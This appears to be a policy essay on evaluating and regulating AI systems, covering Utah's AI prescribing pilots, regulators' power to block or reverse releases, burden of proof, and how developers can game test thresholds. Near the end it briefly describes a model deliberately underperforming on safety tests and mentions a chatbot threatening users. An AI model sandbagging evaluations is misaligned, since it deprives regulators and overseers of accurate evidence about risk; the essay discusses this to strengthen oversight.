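A physician's review shows whether the physician would accept the AI's prescription. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians agree with each other. It would be excellent if they agree 90% of the time, but if they agree 99% of the time, the AI is making a lot of unusual choices. The disagreements also matter more than the agreements, since a disagreement could be about two similar creams or about a rash that isn't acne.

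Physicians may also approve a reasonable-looking prescription that they would not have written themselves. Srivastava would count human review as a safeguard only after testing it with deliberate mistakes. Utah could add fictional patients with wrong prescriptions to the queue and count how many physicians catch. For some real patients, physicians could also choose a treatment before seeing what the AI recommends.

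The first stage provides little evidence about what happens when the AI prescribes alone, because a physician can stop a bad prescription. If none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction, the AI and the physician together are probably safe for at least 97% of patients. The decision to move to the second stage should therefore depend on which prescriptions the physician rejected and how dangerous they would have been.

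The weekly samples could miss a rare fault for a long time. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and physicians review a random 10%. They would see a dangerous one about once every 50 weeks, and the AI would issue about ten in that time. Physicians would probably find the fault sooner if they reviewed unusual cases more often than simple ones.

#### What they leave out

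The reviews measure only whether a physician agrees with the AI, so they can't show whether the acne cleared, or whether the patient used the cream or stopped because it hurt. Nolla would have to contact patients some weeks later to find out.

The stages also include no comparison group. Nolla's chief executive says AI matters most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without. The pilot would support this claim if most of its patients had no other way to see a doctor, but not if they would have booked an appointment anyway. Some patients might also have done just as well with a pharmacy cream.

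Utah could answer these questions with a small randomised trial. Researchers could invite 500 adults who want acne treatment, give half of them immediate access to Nolla, and let the other half get their usual care. Three months later, dermatologists could compare photographs without knowing which group each patient was in. If acne improved in 50% of the comparison group and 62% of the Nolla group, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would show whether the service helps, but it would not detect rare harms.

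Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the FDA might still need to review the system as a medical device.

#### An earlier dispute

Utah has already had to decide whether to suspend a similar pilot. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

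The state refused. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce points out that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a reasonable answer while physicians could stop a dangerous renewal before it reached a pharmacy, but it would be much weaker once they reviewed only a sample. Hooper Lundy also describes how the pilot's incidents were graded against clinicians' decisions, with ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

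Doctronic's stages have one advantage over Nolla's, which is that they count cases separately for each class of drug. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a stage counted only patients, the AI could advance after 100 easy cases, even if it had rarely prescribed one of the treatments on its list.

On 24 November, Utah published a draft law for clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot has meaningful review. The draft is for the 2027 legislative session, so legislators could vote on it before they have Nolla's results.

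### Should evaluators be able to block a release?

In June 2026, two leading developers made proposals that differed on whether the US government could block a model's release. OpenAI proposed that the government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluate the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under it, the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

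In the worked example, 100 systems are worth +480 if the regulator blocks every system the test flags. If it can't block any and developers release all 100, the test changes nothing and the total is −400. If bad publicity leads half of the developers with flagged systems to hold them back, the total is about +40.

Liability could make up for some of the missing power. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would expect to lose money by releasing a flagged system, so it would hold the system back voluntarily. Khan sees liability as the part of OpenAI's plan that would attach consequences to its other duties, but notes that the plan states it only as a general principle. Liability would also work poorly when courts can't tell whether a chatbot caused someone's harm, or when the damage is more than the developer could ever pay.

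The deadline is meant to stop an understaffed agency from holding back safe products indefinitely, but it also rewards developers if the agency stays understaffed. Suppose evaluators finish only half of their tests in time. The 100 systems are worth a total of +40 if the untested ones go on sale and +240 if they have to wait, though waiting delays some safe systems. As a compromise, the regulator could let a developer that has waited past the deadline release its system to a limited number of users, provided the regulator could stop the possible harm.

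The value of a regulator's power to block releases depends on how good its tests are. Khan notes that there are no agreed ways to measure some of the risks in OpenAI's plan, such as losing control of an AI system. If a regulator relied on a bad test, most of the systems it blocked could be safe.

For consequential evaluation, a more important advantage of Anthropic's proposal is the power to reverse a deployment. Most evidence about effects on people arrives after release, when it is too late to block the model. But reversal doesn't work once people have downloaded the model.

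### Acting before there is proof of harm

People who want regulation tied to demonstrated harm argue that almost any technology could hypothetically cause a disaster, and that rules based on speculation can do definite damage to prevent an imaginary disaster. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once we understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues take the milder position that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

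Casper and colleagues reply that this standard delays the rules that would produce the evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study easily measured effects more than others, so a lack of evidence may just mean that nobody has looked.

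They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and periodically reporting how people use a system and what effects it has. In February 2025, the EU was the only one of the seven jurisdictions they compared that had periodic reporting of this kind fully in place.

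This argument is convincing for consequential evaluation, because outsiders can't study usage records they aren't allowed to see. But Casper and colleagues may be too optimistic about the cost and value of paperwork. New York's hiring audits were process regulation too, and they produced very little evidence about discrimination. A reporting duty needs to specify which outcome companies must measure and what they must compare it with, or they will report whatever is convenient.

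Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would put the burden of proof on developers. To address catastrophic risks, they want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, such as that the testers have thought of every serious danger and that a model which fails a test task would also fail at the real task. Development would halt if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justification was inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so a strict version of the rule could stop much of the work on the most capable models.

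#### Harms that can be stopped and harms that can't

Each view does well on one kind of harm and badly on another.

| Approach | An AI tutor that slows learning | A model that helps someone start an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for demonstrated harm | Works if somebody measures learning, though the first pupils lose out | The evidence arrives too late |
| Require evidence, but allow release | Schools find out sooner, at modest cost | May reveal warning signs, but doesn't stop anyone |
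| Halt unless shown to be safe | Keeps good tutors from pupils for little extra safety | Prevents the harm, but gives up the model's benefits |

The worked example explains much of the difference. Suppose the loss of 60 builds up at 10 a year for six years, and the regulator can detect the harm and withdraw the system after one year. A harmful system then causes a loss of 10 instead of 60, which raises the expected value of releasing an untested system from −4 to +6. If the whole loss happens at once, or if the regulator can't withdraw the system, the expected value is still −4.

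So releasing first and learning from experience can be the right policy, but only if someone monitors the effects and has the power to act. Without monitoring, the regulator would not notice the harm after one year, and the loss would again be 60. People who want to wait for demonstrated harm should therefore strongly support rules that require companies to look for it.

A good safety record is only weak evidence that a sudden disaster won't happen. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had the same independent chance of failure, nine successes would be compatible with a failure chance as high as 28% per launch.

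Calling a decision "reversible" can also be misleading, because reversing it doesn't always reverse the harm. A regulator can withdraw a medical chatbot in a day, which limits the number of victims but does not help a patient who has already died after bad advice. When withdrawal can limit the harm this way, a small pilot with close supervision is justified if the expected benefit is large enough. But even a pilot may be too dangerous if the harm could spread after the regulator acts, as an epidemic could.

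It therefore seems reasonable to vary the burden of proof. Developers of widely used products should always have to collect evidence, since they have the data. If a regulator could stop a harm in time, it should usually allow release and have to justify any later withdrawal. If nobody could stop or undo the harm, the developer should have to show before release that the risk is low enough. This would require a judgement about how low is enough, because nobody can show that the risk is zero.

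Regulators also need to be able to act while they investigate. In March 2026, the EU published draft rules that would let the European Commission order interim measures against a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, Uuk (2026) supports this power in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Uuk wants the rules to make clear that the power covers models already on the market, and to let the Commission use it both before and after formal proceedings begin.

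### What waiting costs

Delay can harm people too. Doctronic argues for AI renewals on the grounds that people who can't get a refill in time go without their medicine (Medical Economics, 2026). The company cites survey data showing that new patients in major US cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment. Doctronic has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but running out of blood pressure tablets does put a patient at risk.

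Whether a test justifies the delay depends on how likely systems are to be harmful. Suppose a safe system's benefit of 10 arrives evenly over five years and testing takes one year, leaving a benefit of 8. If 20% of systems are harmful, testing 100 of them first is still worth +336, compared with −400 for releasing them all immediately. If only 5% are harmful, testing first is worth +624, compared with +650 for immediate release, because the delay loses slightly more value than the test adds.

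A regulator can reduce the drawback of waiting by testing a system while some people are already using it, as Utah is doing. It can also exempt low-risk products from the wait and concentrate on those where a harmful result is plausible.

However, a delay does harm only if the product works. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, considers the lack of proof that these tools work a bigger obstacle than policy. Patients would have lost little by waiting for the chatbots in the Oxford trial, because the chatbots helped them no more than a search engine did. A company that asks for faster approval because of its product's benefits should have some evidence of those benefits.

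### How companies could game a threshold

If a regulator fixes the threshold in advance, developers know what they have to achieve, and the regulator can't quietly lower the standard for a popular product. But companies can then optimise for the threshold itself, and they can meet it in several ways without making the product safer.

The simplest way for a developer to get a harmful system past the test is to keep retaking it. In the worked example, a harmful system has a 20% chance of passing. If its developer can take the test five times and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 67%. Nearly all safe systems would pass, but the harm from the harmful systems that passed would slightly outweigh the benefit from the safe ones, so a pass would no longer justify release. The regulator should require developers to register every attempt and should count the failures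 as evidence.

A company can also change which cases count. Nolla could raise its agreement rate by sending every difficult patient to a physician. This might be good medicine, but the AI would look more capable than it is and would help fewer people. In the Doctronic pilot, Utah plans to look at both how often the AI passes cases to physicians and how often physicians agree with it, which would make this tactic easier to spot.

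Some thresholds decide which companies a rule covers. If a rule applies from 10 million users, a company with 12 million might split its product into two apps to stay under the threshold. Casper and colleagues defend rough thresholds, such as the computing power used to train a model, for process rules, because a mistake mostly means unnecessary paperwork. The same threshold would be much harder to defend as grounds for a ban.

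The model itself may also deliberately underperform on the test. Uuk notes that METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model could not have detected this without access to the model's internal reasoning. In the worked example, a clear result would no longer justify release if underperformance reduced the share of harmful systems that the test catches from 80% to below 40%.

Most of the proposed remedies would make the test harder to anticipate. The EU's draft rules would let the Commission make developers switch off any logging that could track its tests, so that developers couldn't adapt a model to the tests. Uuk also wants evaluators to test models with and without their safeguards, and to wait 12 months before taking a job with a developer. Srivastava would have the regulator use the upper end of the uncertainty range, instead of the measured rate, when comparing a result with the threshold,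 so that a company can't pass by running a test too small to find anything.

Outsiders can't criticise a test if all of it is secret, so a regulator could publish the outcome it will measure, the threshold and the method, but keep the questions secret and choose the test sites at random. An AI tutoring company would then know that its pupils had to do better on an unaided mathematics test at the end of the year, but not which schools would take part or what the questions would be.

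Measuring outcomes after release makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent it. A company can still coach pupils for an exam or steer sicker patients away from its service. A regulator can check a second outcome that the company was not aiming for. If pupils' marks rise on the official test but not on a different test of the same mathematics, the tutor has probably taught them to pass the official one.
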